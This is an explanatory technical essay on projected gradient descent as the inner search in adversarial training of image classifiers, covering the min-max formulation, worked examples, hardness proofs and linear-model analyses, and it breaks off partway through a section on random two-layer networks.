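# Projected gradient descent as the inner search in adversarial training, and when its adversaries can be trusted

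## What PGD does and where it sits in adversarial training

Adversarial training is a way to train machine-learning models, mainly image classifiers, so that small deliberate changes to an input do not change the model's answer. Ordinary training does not protect against such changes. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the image classifier GoogLeNet mislabel a photograph by shifting each pixel value by 0.007, which on that network's scale is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. For each training image, adversarial training searches for the nearby version on which the model does worst and trains the model on that version.

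Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual method for the inner search in adversarial training. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still describes PGD as a canonical method for this search and adversarial training as the dominant defence. But PGD only searches locally, taking a fixed number of steps uphill on the loss from its starting point. It may end on the worst point nearby, a fairly bad one, or a harmless one, and we can't tell which from the procedure alone.

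An image classifier takes as input a list $x$ of numbers between 0 and 1, with one number per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour one. It computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, measures how badly those scores match the correct label $y$. The common choice is cross-entropy, which converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, then takes minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class. This loss is near zero when the classifier is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong.

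Training computes the gradient of this loss with respect to $\theta$ and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. Carrying the same calculation back one stage further gives the gradient with respect to $x$. PGD relies only on this input gradient, which has one entry per pixel value. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly.

Defining "nearby" also requires a norm, which measures the size of the change $\delta$ to the image. The perturbation ball is the set of all changes of size at most $\epsilon$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, size is the largest change to any single value, so the ball is a box in which each value can move by up to $\epsilon$ regardless of the others. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, size is Euclidean length, so a larger change to one value leaves less room to change the others.

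The difference is large. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, sets $\epsilon$ to 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$. Within the $\ell_\infty$ box, all 3,072 values of an image can change by about 0.031 at once. The $\ell_2$ ball allows one value to change by 0.5 if the rest stay fixed, but only about 0.009 per value if all change equally.

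An adversarial example is then an image $x + \delta$, with $\delta$ in the ball, that the model misclassifies. The norm and the radius are part of the definition, and a badly chosen radius makes the problem meaningless. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an adversary who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey. A norm ball is also a crude approximation of what people find similar. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defends it only as a way to make the adversary's power explicit and reproducible, which seems about right.

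### The min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues put the aim of adversarial training into one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big( \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big)$$

The maximum inside the brackets is the inner problem, in which an attacker holds the model fixed and looks for the allowed perturbation of one image that gives the highest loss. The minimum outside is the outer problem, in which we train a robust model by choosing parameters that make the average of those maxima as small as possible. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

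Because the maximum sits inside the minimum, the adversary chooses the perturbation after training has set the parameters and can exploit their exact values. The online tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* interprets this as an assumption that the adversary has full knowledge of the model. This standard is demanding, but meeting it gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attack method. If the inner maximum is close to zero for an image, no perturbation in the ball fools the model on that image.

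In practice training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of images, the training program

1. runs PGD on every image against the current parameters, which yields a perturbation $\delta$ for each;
2. holds those perturbations fixed and computes the gradient of the loss at $x+\delta$ with respect to $\theta$;
3. averages these gradients over the batch and moves $\theta$ a small step against the average.

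Many versions of adversarial training also include some loss on the clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the clean and perturbed losses equally in 2014, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) does the same.

The first of those steps is difficult because a network's loss is not concave in $\delta$, so it can have many separate peaks of different heights inside one ball. Exact solvers exist, but they need an integer program for each image on each pass through the data, which the tutorial chapter dismisses as impractical for training. The training loop therefore uses the perturbation PGD finds, which may not be the maximizer specified in the formula.

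### The update, step by step

PGD begins at a random point of the ball, $\delta_0$, and then repeats one line. For the $\ell_\infty$ box it reads

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi\big(\delta_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_t, y))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, sign replaces each entry of the gradient by +1, −1 or 0, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which brings the result back into the ball if the step has left it.

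Under an $\ell_\infty$ constraint, PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry because this gives the largest first-order increase in the loss. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and $v$ a small step. The loss changes by roughly $\sum_i g_i v_i$. If no entry of $v$ may exceed $\alpha$ in size, each product is at most $\alpha |g_i|$, and it reaches that maximum exactly when $v_i = \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures only the largest change, so once one pixel has moved by $\alpha$, the others can move that far without increasing the norm, and even a pixel with a tiny gradient can add to the loss. The total gain is $\alpha \sum_i |g_i|$, which tends to grow with the number of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues use this to explain how thousands of invisible changes can add up to one large change in the output.

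The $\ell_2$ norm limits the combined size of the changes to all pixels, so the best small step follows the gradient, scaled to length $\alpha$. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, treat this rule and the sign step as steepest ascent under different norms. They discard the gradient's length because raw gradients at the clean images are typically too small for efficient progress. Mądry and colleagues chose sign steps because they make the step size easier to set.

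*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) finds that the sign-step attack amounts to the textbook projected gradient method with a step-size rule under which it can fail to converge, even on convex problems. A sign step is the same length near a maximum as far from it, so if the maximum lies in the interior of the box, the search can keep jumping back and forth across it. If the maximum is at a corner, the constant step length does no harm because the projection holds the point in place.

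Projection moves $\delta$ to the closest point of the ball in Euclidean distance. For the box, this means clipping, so any entry of $\delta$ above $\epsilon$ becomes $\epsilon$ and any entry below $-\epsilon$ becomes $-\epsilon$. For the $\ell_2$ ball, it means rescaling any $\delta$ longer than $\epsilon$ to length $\epsilon$ without changing its direction. Implementations for images usually clip once more to keep every pixel value between 0 and 1.

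PGD starts from a random point, whereas its direct predecessor, the basic iterative method, started from the clean image. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced that method, which repeats small sign steps with clipping, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). The tutorial chapter explains that training with searches that start at the clean image can produce a loss surface that is shallow exactly at the training images and steep a tiny distance away, which makes the first search direction useless. A random start makes this failure less likely.

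Implementations also differ in which point they return. Plain PGD returns the last one, even if an earlier one had a higher loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed Auto-PGD, a variant that returns the highest-loss point it found. A restart is a new run from another random point, and the attack keeps the best result across runs. Durgule's recent evaluation, which is fairly typical, uses 20 steps of size $\epsilon/4$ with three restarts and counts the worst outcome for the model on each image. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarts within a batch during training, because each image gets a new random start the next time it appears.

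The name causes some confusion because the attack increases the loss $L$. Optimisation textbooks usually state their methods for minimisation, and in those terms the attack is projected gradient descent on $-L$, which is equivalent to projected gradient ascent on $L$.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues is the one-step case. It starts at the clean image and takes a single sign step of full size $\epsilon$:

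$$\delta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

This step lands on a corner of the box (provided no gradient entry is zero), so no projection is needed. If the loss were linear across the box, that corner would be the true maximum. But a network's loss curves, and the more it curves within the box, the less accurately the gradient at the centre predicts the loss at the corners.

### Two pixels by hand

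Take an image of only two pixels, with values 0.60 and 0.30, and a model that chooses between two classes. Let $\epsilon$ be 0.1 and the step size 0.04. Suppose that inside the box the loss is

$$L = 0.55 + \delta_1 - 0.5\,\delta_2 + 15\,\delta_1\delta_2$$

The formula is invented, and its last term adds curvature. The gradient is $(1 + 15\delta_2,\; -0.5 + 15\delta_1)$. With two classes, the model misclassifies an image exactly when it gives the correct class a probability below one half, or equivalently when the cross-entropy loss is above 0.693. The clean image has a loss of 0.55, so the model classifies it correctly.

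Let the random start be (0.05, −0.03).

| Step | Perturbation before | Input gradient | After the sign step | After clipping | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.05, −0.03) | (0.55, 0.25) | (0.09, 0.01) | (0.09, 0.01) | 0.649 |
| 2 | (0.09, 0.01) | (1.15, 0.85) | (0.13, 0.05) | (0.10, 0.05) | 0.700 |
| 3 | (0.10, 0.05) | (1.75, 1.00) | (0.14, 0.09) | (0.10, 0.09) | 0.740 |

Clipping first takes effect in step 2, where it limits the first pixel to 0.10 instead of 0.13, while the second pixel moves its full 0.04. By then the loss has passed 0.693 and the search has found an adversarial example. The fourth step reaches the corner (0.10, 0.10), where the loss is 0.75. Every later step leaves the box, and clipping returns it to the same corner. The formula is linear in each pixel separately, so its maximum over the box must lie at a corner. The four corners have losses of 0.75, 0.65, 0.55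 and 0.25, so PGD has found the true maximum.

FGSM does badly here. The gradient at the clean image is (1, −0.5), so FGSM moves to (0.10, −0.10). A linear estimate predicts a loss of 0.70 at that point, but the actual loss is 0.55, no higher than at the start, because the loss surface's curvature cancels the whole predicted gain.

If we run PGD again from (−0.06, −0.08), the gradient is (−0.2, −1.4). Both components are negative, so one clipped step takes the search to (−0.10, −0.10), where the loss is 0.65 and the model still classifies the point correctly. The gradient there still points out of the box, so further steps won't move the search. Somebody who made only this run would report that the attack failed, even though there is an adversarial example in the opposite corner. In two dimensions, one can catch this mistake by checking every corner, but an image from MNIST, a standard set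 of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so its box has $2^{784}$ corners, far too many to check.

### The original training settings

Mądry and colleagues trained on MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.3$ and 40 PGD steps of size 0.01, and on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon = 8/255$ and 7 steps of size 2/255.

In these searches, an MNIST pixel can move at most 0.4 in total, across a box 0.6 wide. A mid-grey pixel that starts at the bottom edge and moves up at every step ends only 0.1 above its original value, well short of the top edge. If it starts at a uniformly random point in the box, it reaches the top edge with probability 2/3. On CIFAR-10, the total movement is at most 14/255 across a box 16/255 wide, so the probability is 7/8. Even when the gradient keeps pointing the right way, these searches therefore often stop slightly inside the corner they are heading for. Experiments are needed to determine whether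 this matters for training.

Longer searches take more compute because each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. The CIFAR-10 recipe needs about eight times as many passes as ordinary training, and the MNIST recipe about 41 times as many. Much of the interest in weaker searches comes from wanting to reduce this compute.

### Three meanings of trust

A claim that PGD is "reliable" can mean quite different things, and evidence for one of them can be worthless for another.

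It can mean that PGD finds a misclassification whenever the ball contains one. This is what matters when testing a finished model, where the usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. How high the loss gets does not affect this measure. In the two-pixel example, the search had already found a misclassification at a loss of 0.70, so continuing to 0.75 made no difference to robust accuracy.

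It can also mean that PGD gets close to the highest loss in the ball, which is the inner maximum in the min-max formula. With two classes, the point of highest cross-entropy is misclassified if any point in the ball is, but with three or more it may not be. Suppose that at one point the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and each of two rivals 0.30. The loss is 0.92, and the answer is right. At another point, the correct class has 0.48 and a single rival has 0.52, so the loss is 0.73 and the answer is wrong. A perfect maximiser of cross-entropy would select the first point over the second, even though the first is correctly classified. Cross-entropy is a surrogate loss, a smooth quantity used in place of the error count, which has no useful gradient. Whether the model makes an error depends on the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other.

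In the remaining sense, which concerns training, PGD can be trusted if updating the model with the parameter gradient at the point it returns lowers the true inner maximum. Danskin's theorem supports this when the point is an exact maximiser, but Maini and colleagues concede that it does not strictly apply to the approximate ones PGD finds. In the run that got stuck at 0.65, an update computed at that point lowers the loss in that corner, but it might lower, raise or not change the loss in the 0.75 corner. However, training visits each image many times from different random starts, so a search that often misses the maximum on a single try could still train the model adequately, and this kind of trust, unlike the other two, does not obviously depend on any one run.

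### A failed search proves nothing

PGD can err only by missing an adversarial example that exists. If it returns a misclassified image, anyone can confirm the result by running the model on that image. But if it fails to find one, either the ball contains no adversarial example or the search missed it, and the output looks the same in both cases.

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and PGD then fools it on 400 of those. This is usually reported as a robust accuracy of 50%, but the true figure is at most 50% and could be far lower. Croce and colleagues note that any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and that a poor choice of step size or number of steps makes a model look more robust than it is. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no point in the ball changes the model's answer. They report that these bounds are often far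 below the true robust accuracy for models not trained with certification in mind. Testing more images makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the overestimate, because every adversarial example that PGD misses raises the reported figure.

Zhao writes that a single failed attack is not evidence of robustness. This is correct as a rule against treating failure as proof, but taken literally it is a bit too strong, because a failure by a search that rarely misses should raise confidence somewhat. How rarely PGD misses, and on which models, is an open question.

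The training loss is also biased low, because the value PGD reaches can equal the inner maximum or fall below it but never exceed it. Adversarial training therefore in effect minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss it is meant to minimise. That bound can fall because the model has become robust throughout the ball, or because its input gradients have become useless for finding the adversarial examples that remain, a defect known as gradient masking. The two cases look alike on a plot of the training loss.

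## Proofs for the general case and for linear models

How often PGD misses an adversarial example depends on the model, and there are proofs for two extremes. Assuming P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can find an adversarial example every time one exists for neural networks in general, so PGD must sometimes miss. For a linear classifier with two classes, PGD with the usual loss reaches the exact maximum in a few steps.

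### A network built from a logic problem

Many image classifiers are ReLU networks. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies one given set of linear constraints and produces an output that satisfies another. Searching for an adversarial example in an $\ell_\infty$ box is a problem of this type, because the box puts two linear constraints on each pixel and a wrong answer is a linear condition on the class scores.

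When an NP-complete problem has a solution, there is a short proof that one exists, which a computer can check in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Every other problem with this property can be translated into the NP-complete one, so a polynomial-time algorithm for that problem would give one for all of them. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that no such algorithm exists.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired two gaps in the proof by Katz and colleagues. First, the adversarial input itself was supposed to serve as the short proof that one exists, but nothing limited how many digits it might need. Sälzer and Lange instead record which ReLUs are on. With that fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program finds a suitable input or shows that there is none. Second, a small piece of network meant to force each input close to 0 or 1 also accepted every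 value in between.

Their reduction for a network with one hidden layer is short enough to give here. It starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula has $n$ true-or-false variables and $m$ clauses, each joining three variables or negated variables with "or", and the question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. Give each variable a pixel $x_i$ between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and count a negated variable as $1-x_i$. The network computes

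$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|x_i - \tfrac12\right| \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \max(0,\, 1 - s_j)$$

where $s_j$ is the sum of the three values in clause $j$. Two ReLUs make each absolute value. The first sum reaches its highest possible value, $n/2$, only when every pixel is exactly 0 or 1, and at such a point the second sum counts the false clauses. So $f$ reaches $n/2$ exactly when the formula has a solution.

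A classifier needs a threshold with some room on either side, and $f$ leaves that room. Suppose the formula has no solution and each clause uses three different variables. Round each pixel of any image to the nearer of 0 and 1. Some clause is false at the rounded point. If its three pixels were at distances $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ from their rounded values, those distances lower the first sum by $d_1+d_2+d_3$, and the clause's penalty is at least $1-(d_1+d_2+d_3)$. Together these reductions total at least 1, so $f$ never exceeds $n/2-1$.

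Let the classifier answer A when $f$ is below $n/2-1/2$ and B otherwise. A grey image with every pixel at 1/2 has $f=0$, so the classifier answers A. The box of radius 1/2 around this image contains an image that the classifier labels B if and only if the formula has a solution. The same argument works for any smaller radius $\epsilon$, because rescaling the first layer's weights shrinks the box.

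PGD can fail even in the smallest case, the single clause "$X_1$ or $X_2$ or $X_3$". Seven of the eight corners make the clause true, and the threshold is 1. Suppose all three pixels start below 1/2. While their sum is above 1, every entry of the gradient is −1, so PGD lowers all three. Once the sum drops below 1, the clause adds +1 to each entry, the gradient becomes zero, and PGD stops at $f=1/2$, below the threshold. One random start in eight ends this way. A few restarts would fix this, but larger formulas can have many more points where PGD gets stuck. Unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time, no number of steps and restarts that grows polynomially with the size of the network is enough for every formula.

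Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard even when all weights and constants come from three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. An algorithm with such a guarantee would have to distinguish a maximum of zero from a positive one, which is already hard.

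A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear on each, so a brute-force solver can list the regions and solve a linear program in every one. For $d$ inputs and $\ell-1$ hidden layers of width $n$, this takes time of order $n^{(\ell-1)d}$, up to a polynomial factor. Froese and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed depth, no algorithm's exponent can grow more slowly than $d$, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Making the network shallow therefore doesn't remove the difficulty for images, where $d$ is in the hundreds or thousands.

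### Quadratic classifiers

The problem is hard even for classifiers simpler than neural networks. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) considers classifiers that output the sign of a degree-two polynomial in the pixels. The two-pixel loss worked by hand earlier was a polynomial of this kind, with one product term. With $n$ pixels, every pair can have its own coefficient $a_{ij}$, and the attacker has to maximise $\sum a_{ij}\delta_i\delta_j$ over the box. A term with a positive coefficient is largest when its two perturbations have equal signs, and a term with a negative coefficient is largest when they have opposite signs. When many pairs overlap, these requirements can conflict. Choosing the best signs is NP-hard, so checking whether such a classifier is robust at a single point is also NP-hard.

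Awasthi and colleagues get a guarantee by allowing the attacker a larger radius. With high probability, their polynomial-time algorithm either finds an adversarial example in a box of radius $C\epsilon\sqrt{\log n}$, where $C$ is a constant and $n$ is the number of pixels, or proves that the box of radius $\epsilon$ contains none. For 3,072 pixels, the square root is about 2.8. The algorithm replaces each pixel's change with a vector, which turns the problem into a semidefinite program, an efficiently solvable convex problem. It then uses randomness to convert the vectors back into numbers. Removing the $\sqrt{\log n}$ would require progress on a well-studied open problem in approximation algorithms. PGD stays within radius $\epsilon$, but it never proves that the box contains no adversarial example.

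### What hardness leaves open

These theorems are about the worst network of each size. The weights of the network above were set to encode a logical formula rather than learned from photographs. Katz and colleagues observe that solvers for logical formulas often run reasonably fast although their problem is NP-complete. They wrote an early complete verifier and used it to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. NP-completeness doesn't determine how often PGD fails on trained networks, so it isn't evidence that PGD usually fails on them.

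PGD can also miss adversarial examples that an efficient algorithm can find. Awasthi and colleagues adapted their semidefinite program to networks with one hidden layer, though without a guarantee as clean as the one for polynomials. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST using Mądry and colleagues' method with $\epsilon=0.3$, then attacked it with both PGD and the new program. The new attack found adversarial examples for 244 of 800 images where PGD had failed, and for 297 of 300 where PGD had succeeded. Because the new attack runs in polynomial time, computational hardness does not explain PGD's failure on those 244 images. It is unclear how many of them PGD would have caught with a longer run and more restarts. The new attack took about 200 seconds for each program it solved, which is far too slow for training.

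### The exact adversary for a linear classifier

At the other extreme the whole problem fits on a few lines. Let a classifier have two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and let $w\cdot x+b$ be the score of the first minus the score of the second. The margin is then $y(w\cdot x+b)$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes it by

$$y\,w\cdot\delta = \sum_i y\,w_i\,\delta_i$$

The argument that justified the sign step applies to this sum too, and because the score is linear, it holds for the whole box and not only for small steps. The worst perturbation is therefore

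$$\delta^* = -y\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$$

and it lowers the margin by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Cross-entropy with two classes always rises as the margin falls, so $\delta^*$ also gives the highest loss. If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, a pixel close to either end simply moves as far as it can, and the same pixel-by-pixel argument works.

The formula doesn't contain $x$, so the same perturbation is worst for every image with a given label, as Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues point out in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*. They mainly study what happens when a linear model trains against this exact adversary, which is a question about the outer problem.

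If a colour image has 3,072 values and every weight is 0.01 in size, the absolute weights add up to 30.72. With $\epsilon=8/255$, the worst-case perturbation lowers the margin by 30.72 × 8/255, or about 0.96. The model will then misclassify any image whose correct class it had given a probability below about 72%. Pushing each value up or down by $\epsilon$ at random typically shifts the margin by only about 0.017, because nearly all the changes cancel. In an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.5, the margin can fall by at most $0.5\|w\|_2$, or about 0.28.

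For a linear model, the input gradient of the cross-entropy is a negative number times $y\,w$, so its signs are $-y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ everywhere in the box. Each PGD step therefore moves every pixel by $\alpha$ toward $\delta^*$. Starting from the centre, PGD reaches $\delta^*$ in $\epsilon/\alpha$ steps, rounded up, and FGSM reaches it in one. With the settings of Mądry and colleagues, PGD needs 4 steps on CIFAR-10, where they take 7, and 30 on MNIST, where they take 40.

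For a linear model, a random start can only delay the search, at most doubling the number of steps it needs. The original settings don't always allow enough steps, so some pixels stop short of the edge. On CIFAR-10, the average shortfall is 0.125/255, and the margin falls by 98% of the maximum. On MNIST, the average shortfall is 0.033 out of 0.3, and the margin falls by 89% of the maximum. The incomplete searches described earlier would therefore matter little for CIFAR-10 if the network were linear, and somewhat more for MNIST.

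All of this relies on a loss that keeps rising as the margin falls. The hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-\text{margin})$, which Balcan and colleagues use, is flat at zero once the margin exceeds 1. If the weights in the example are doubled to 0.02 and the clean margin is 1.2, the worst perturbation lowers the margin by 1.93, and the model misclassifies the perturbed image. But the gradient is zero at the clean image, and a random start shifts the margin by only about 0.02, so the gradient is still zero there. PGD on the hinge loss therefore never moves from its starting point and misses the adversarial example, even though the model is linear.

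### Squared loss and the wrong maximum

Squared loss has no flat region, and yet the starting point can decide the outcome. Suppose the model outputs a number $w\cdot x+b$ and training penalises its squared distance from the label. Write $r$ for the error on the clean image, the output minus the label. The attacker maximises

$$(r + w\cdot\delta)^2$$

Over the box, $w\cdot\delta$ can take any value from $-\epsilon\|w\|_1$ to $+\epsilon\|w\|_1$. The squared error is largest when the perturbation increases the existing error as much as possible. The corner $\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(r)\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ does this and gives a loss of $(|r|+\epsilon\|w\|_1)^2$. If $|r|$ is smaller than $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, the opposite corner is a second local maximum, with a loss of $(\epsilon\|w\|_1-|r|)^2$. At that corner, the perturbation cancels the original error and creates one in the other direction.

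The gradient is $2(r+w\cdot\delta)\,w$. At the centre, its entries have the same signs as those of $r\,w$, so PGD moves toward the global maximum. (If $r$ is exactly zero, the gradient vanishes and PGD stays at the centre, which is a point of lowest loss.) From a random start $\delta_0$, the direction depends on the sign of $r+w\cdot\delta_0$. If $\delta_0$ has already reversed the sign of the error, PGD climbs to the corner with the smaller local maximum, and with small enough steps it never crosses back.

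With a single pixel, this can be costly. Let $\epsilon|w|$ be 1 and $r$ be 0.5. A uniformly random start goes the wrong way a quarter of the time, and then PGD returns a loss of 0.25 instead of 2.25. With 3,072 pixels the picture is quite different. Using weights of 0.01 and $\epsilon=8/255$ again, the random start shifts the output by only about 0.01:

| Clean error $r$ | Chance of the wrong corner | Loss at the global maximum | Loss at the other corner |
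|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | practically zero | 1.132 | 0.746 |
| 0.03 | 0.1% | 0.988 | 0.872 |
| 0.01 | 16% | 0.948 | 0.910 |
| 0.001 | 46% | 0.931 | 0.927 |

The random start goes wrong often only when the clean error $r$ is tiny, and then the two corners are almost equally bad, because the gap between them is $4|r|\epsilon\|w\|_1$. This depends on the weight being spread over many pixels. A model that relied on a handful of them would behave more like the single-pixel case.

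An attacker who wants misclassifications can do better with a search that ends at the corner with the lower loss. Suppose the label is 1, the clean output is 1.1 and $\epsilon\|w\|_1 = 1.2$, and the model predicts the class +1 whenever its output is positive. The global maximum raises the output to 2.3, which gives a loss of 1.69 but leaves the prediction correct. The model misclassifies the input at the other corner, where the output is −0.1 and the loss is 1.21.

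*Understanding the Convergence of Adversarial Training for Overparameterized Linear Neural Networks* (Thaker, 2019) analyses the same problem for two-layer linear networks. With no ReLU between the layers, the two weight matrices multiply to give a single vector $w$, so the output is linear in the image however many hidden units there are. The same is true of deeper linear networks. The introduction describes a result for $\ell_p$ balls, but the proof is for an $\ell_2$ sphere, where the two maxima lie in the directions $w$ and $-w$ from the centre. Thaker proves that projected gradient ascent from the centre reaches the global maximum, assuming that it finds a stationary point. Strictly, the theorem also needs the exception for $r=0$.

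For random starts, Thaker's theorem covers only an untrained network with random initial weights. It assumes that these weights make $w$ Gaussian and that the data lie uniformly on a sphere whose radius is $\epsilon$ plus the largest label. The search then reaches the global maximum with probability at least 95% over the draw of the data, the weights and the start. The 95% figure deserves some caution because the proof leaves its constants unspecified. With $\epsilon=1$, a normal approximation gives a failure rate of about 6% for data at radius 5, the setting in the thesis's experiments, and about 14% at radius 2, the radius the theorem prescribes for labels of 0 and 1.

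Training makes random starts worse because, as the network fits the labels, the clean errors shrink and the surface where the error changes sign moves closer to each data point. The chance of starting on the wrong side therefore rises towards one half. Thaker checked this on a linear network with 100 inputs, 150 hidden units and random labels, by running the search 50 times at each training iteration for six data points. The runs ended close together at initialisation and further apart as training went on. However, Thaker measured the distance between the end points, not the loss given up, and by the calculation above that loss can be small even when the distance is large.

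This result doesn't fit well with the usual reason for random starts, which is that training can make the loss surface misleading right at the training images. In a linear model with squared loss, the centre is the better start, and with cross-entropy both starts lead to the same corner. We therefore can't use the linear case to choose between them for a real network. When Thaker put ReLUs back in, repeated searches ended at different points even before training. The average distance between those points was 0.99 with 100 hidden units, 0.40 with 500 and 0.39 with 1,000.

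## Proofs that gradient steps succeed on some nonlinear networks

For a linear classifier, the gradient has the same direction everywhere in the ball, so every PGD step leads towards the worst perturbation. In a nonlinear network, the gradient's direction changes as PGD moves through the ball, and if it changes too much, PGD can miss the worst perturbation.

A smooth loss doesn't guarantee that PGD will find a maximum. Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, study PGD on a loss with a continuous gradient as the step size approaches zero. The loss never falls along the path, but the path can stop wherever the gradient vanishes or points straight out of the ball, and some of these points are saddle points rather than maxima. A proof that PGD succeeds therefore needs another property of the network, usually a limit on its curvature.

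### How much curvature the search tolerates

Let $f(x)$ be the single number that a two-class network outputs, whose sign decides the class. Let $g$ be the gradient of $f$ at the clean image, and let $H$ be the maximum rate at which the gradient changes with distance in the $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ around that image. For a smooth network, $H$ is the largest norm of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, in the ball. For any perturbation $\delta$ in the ball, the linear estimate $g\cdot\delta$ of the change in $f$ is then wrong by at most $H\epsilon^2/2$.

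So no perturbation can change the output by more than $\epsilon\|g\| + H\epsilon^2/2$, while a single step of length $\epsilon$ along the gradient, or against it, changes the output by at least $\epsilon\|g\| - H\epsilon^2/2$. The step falls short of the best perturbation by at most $H\epsilon^2$. As a share of the linear gain $\epsilon\|g\|$, that is

$$\frac{H\epsilon}{\|g\|}$$

If this ratio is 0.01, one step achieves about 99% of the largest possible change.

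Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, use a search that jumps to the edge of the ball in the direction of the gradient, recomputes the gradient there and jumps again. They show that this search converges if $K<1$, where $K$ is twice the ratio above.

When $H$ is taken over the whole ball, $K<1$ also rules out a second local maximum. At a maximum on the edge, the gradient points straight outwards, so the unit gradients at two maxima a distance $D$ apart differ by $D/\epsilon$. The gradients themselves differ by at most $HD$, and each has length at least $\|g\|-H\epsilon$, so the unit gradients differ by at most $HD/(\|g\|-H\epsilon)$. Two separate maxima can therefore exist only if $\|g\|\le 2H\epsilon$, which means $K\ge 1$.

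The two-pixel loss we worked through by hand earlier has $H=15$ and $\|g\|\approx 1.12$. For $\epsilon=0.1$ this gives $K\approx 2.7$, and the loss does have two local maxima on the $\ell_2$ ball of that radius. When $\epsilon$ is below about $0.037$, the loss can have only one local maximum on the ball.

### Networks with random weights

Most of the theorems concern networks whose weights are independent Gaussian random numbers, as they are before training. Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, assuming that each layer is much narrower than the one before it. They showed that, for an input $x$ with $d$ pixel values, gradient descent with very small steps changes the sign of the output within a distance of $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors, with probability approaching one as $d$ grows.

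The proof shows that the gradient never becomes small enough for the path to stall before the output changes sign. Over such a small distance, only a few of the clearly active ReLUs switch off. The columns of a wide random matrix still span the output space after a large share of them is removed, so switching off those units can't cancel the gradient.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, extended the result to wide networks and replaced the many small steps with one. Their network has $k$ hidden units and computes

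$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\,\psi(w_j\cdot x)$$

Here $\psi$ is the activation function, each $a_j$ is +1 or −1 at random, and each weight vector $w_j$ has Gaussian entries of variance $1/d$, which makes it about 1 long. The input has length $\sqrt d$. Three estimates carry the argument:

1. Each term $\psi(w_j\cdot x)$ has size about 1. A sum of $k$ such terms with random signs has size about $\sqrt k$, so after the division the output has size about 1.
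2. The gradient is a sum of the vectors $w_j$ with random signs and weights $\psi'(w_j\cdot x)$, again divided by $\sqrt k$. Its length is also about 1.
3. The second derivative in a fixed direction $u$ contains the factors $(w_j\cdot u)^2$, which are about $1/d$, so it has size about $1/d$. The worst direction is worse by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, because a space of $d$ dimensions has exponentially many distinct directions. The Hessian's norm is therefore about $1/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors.

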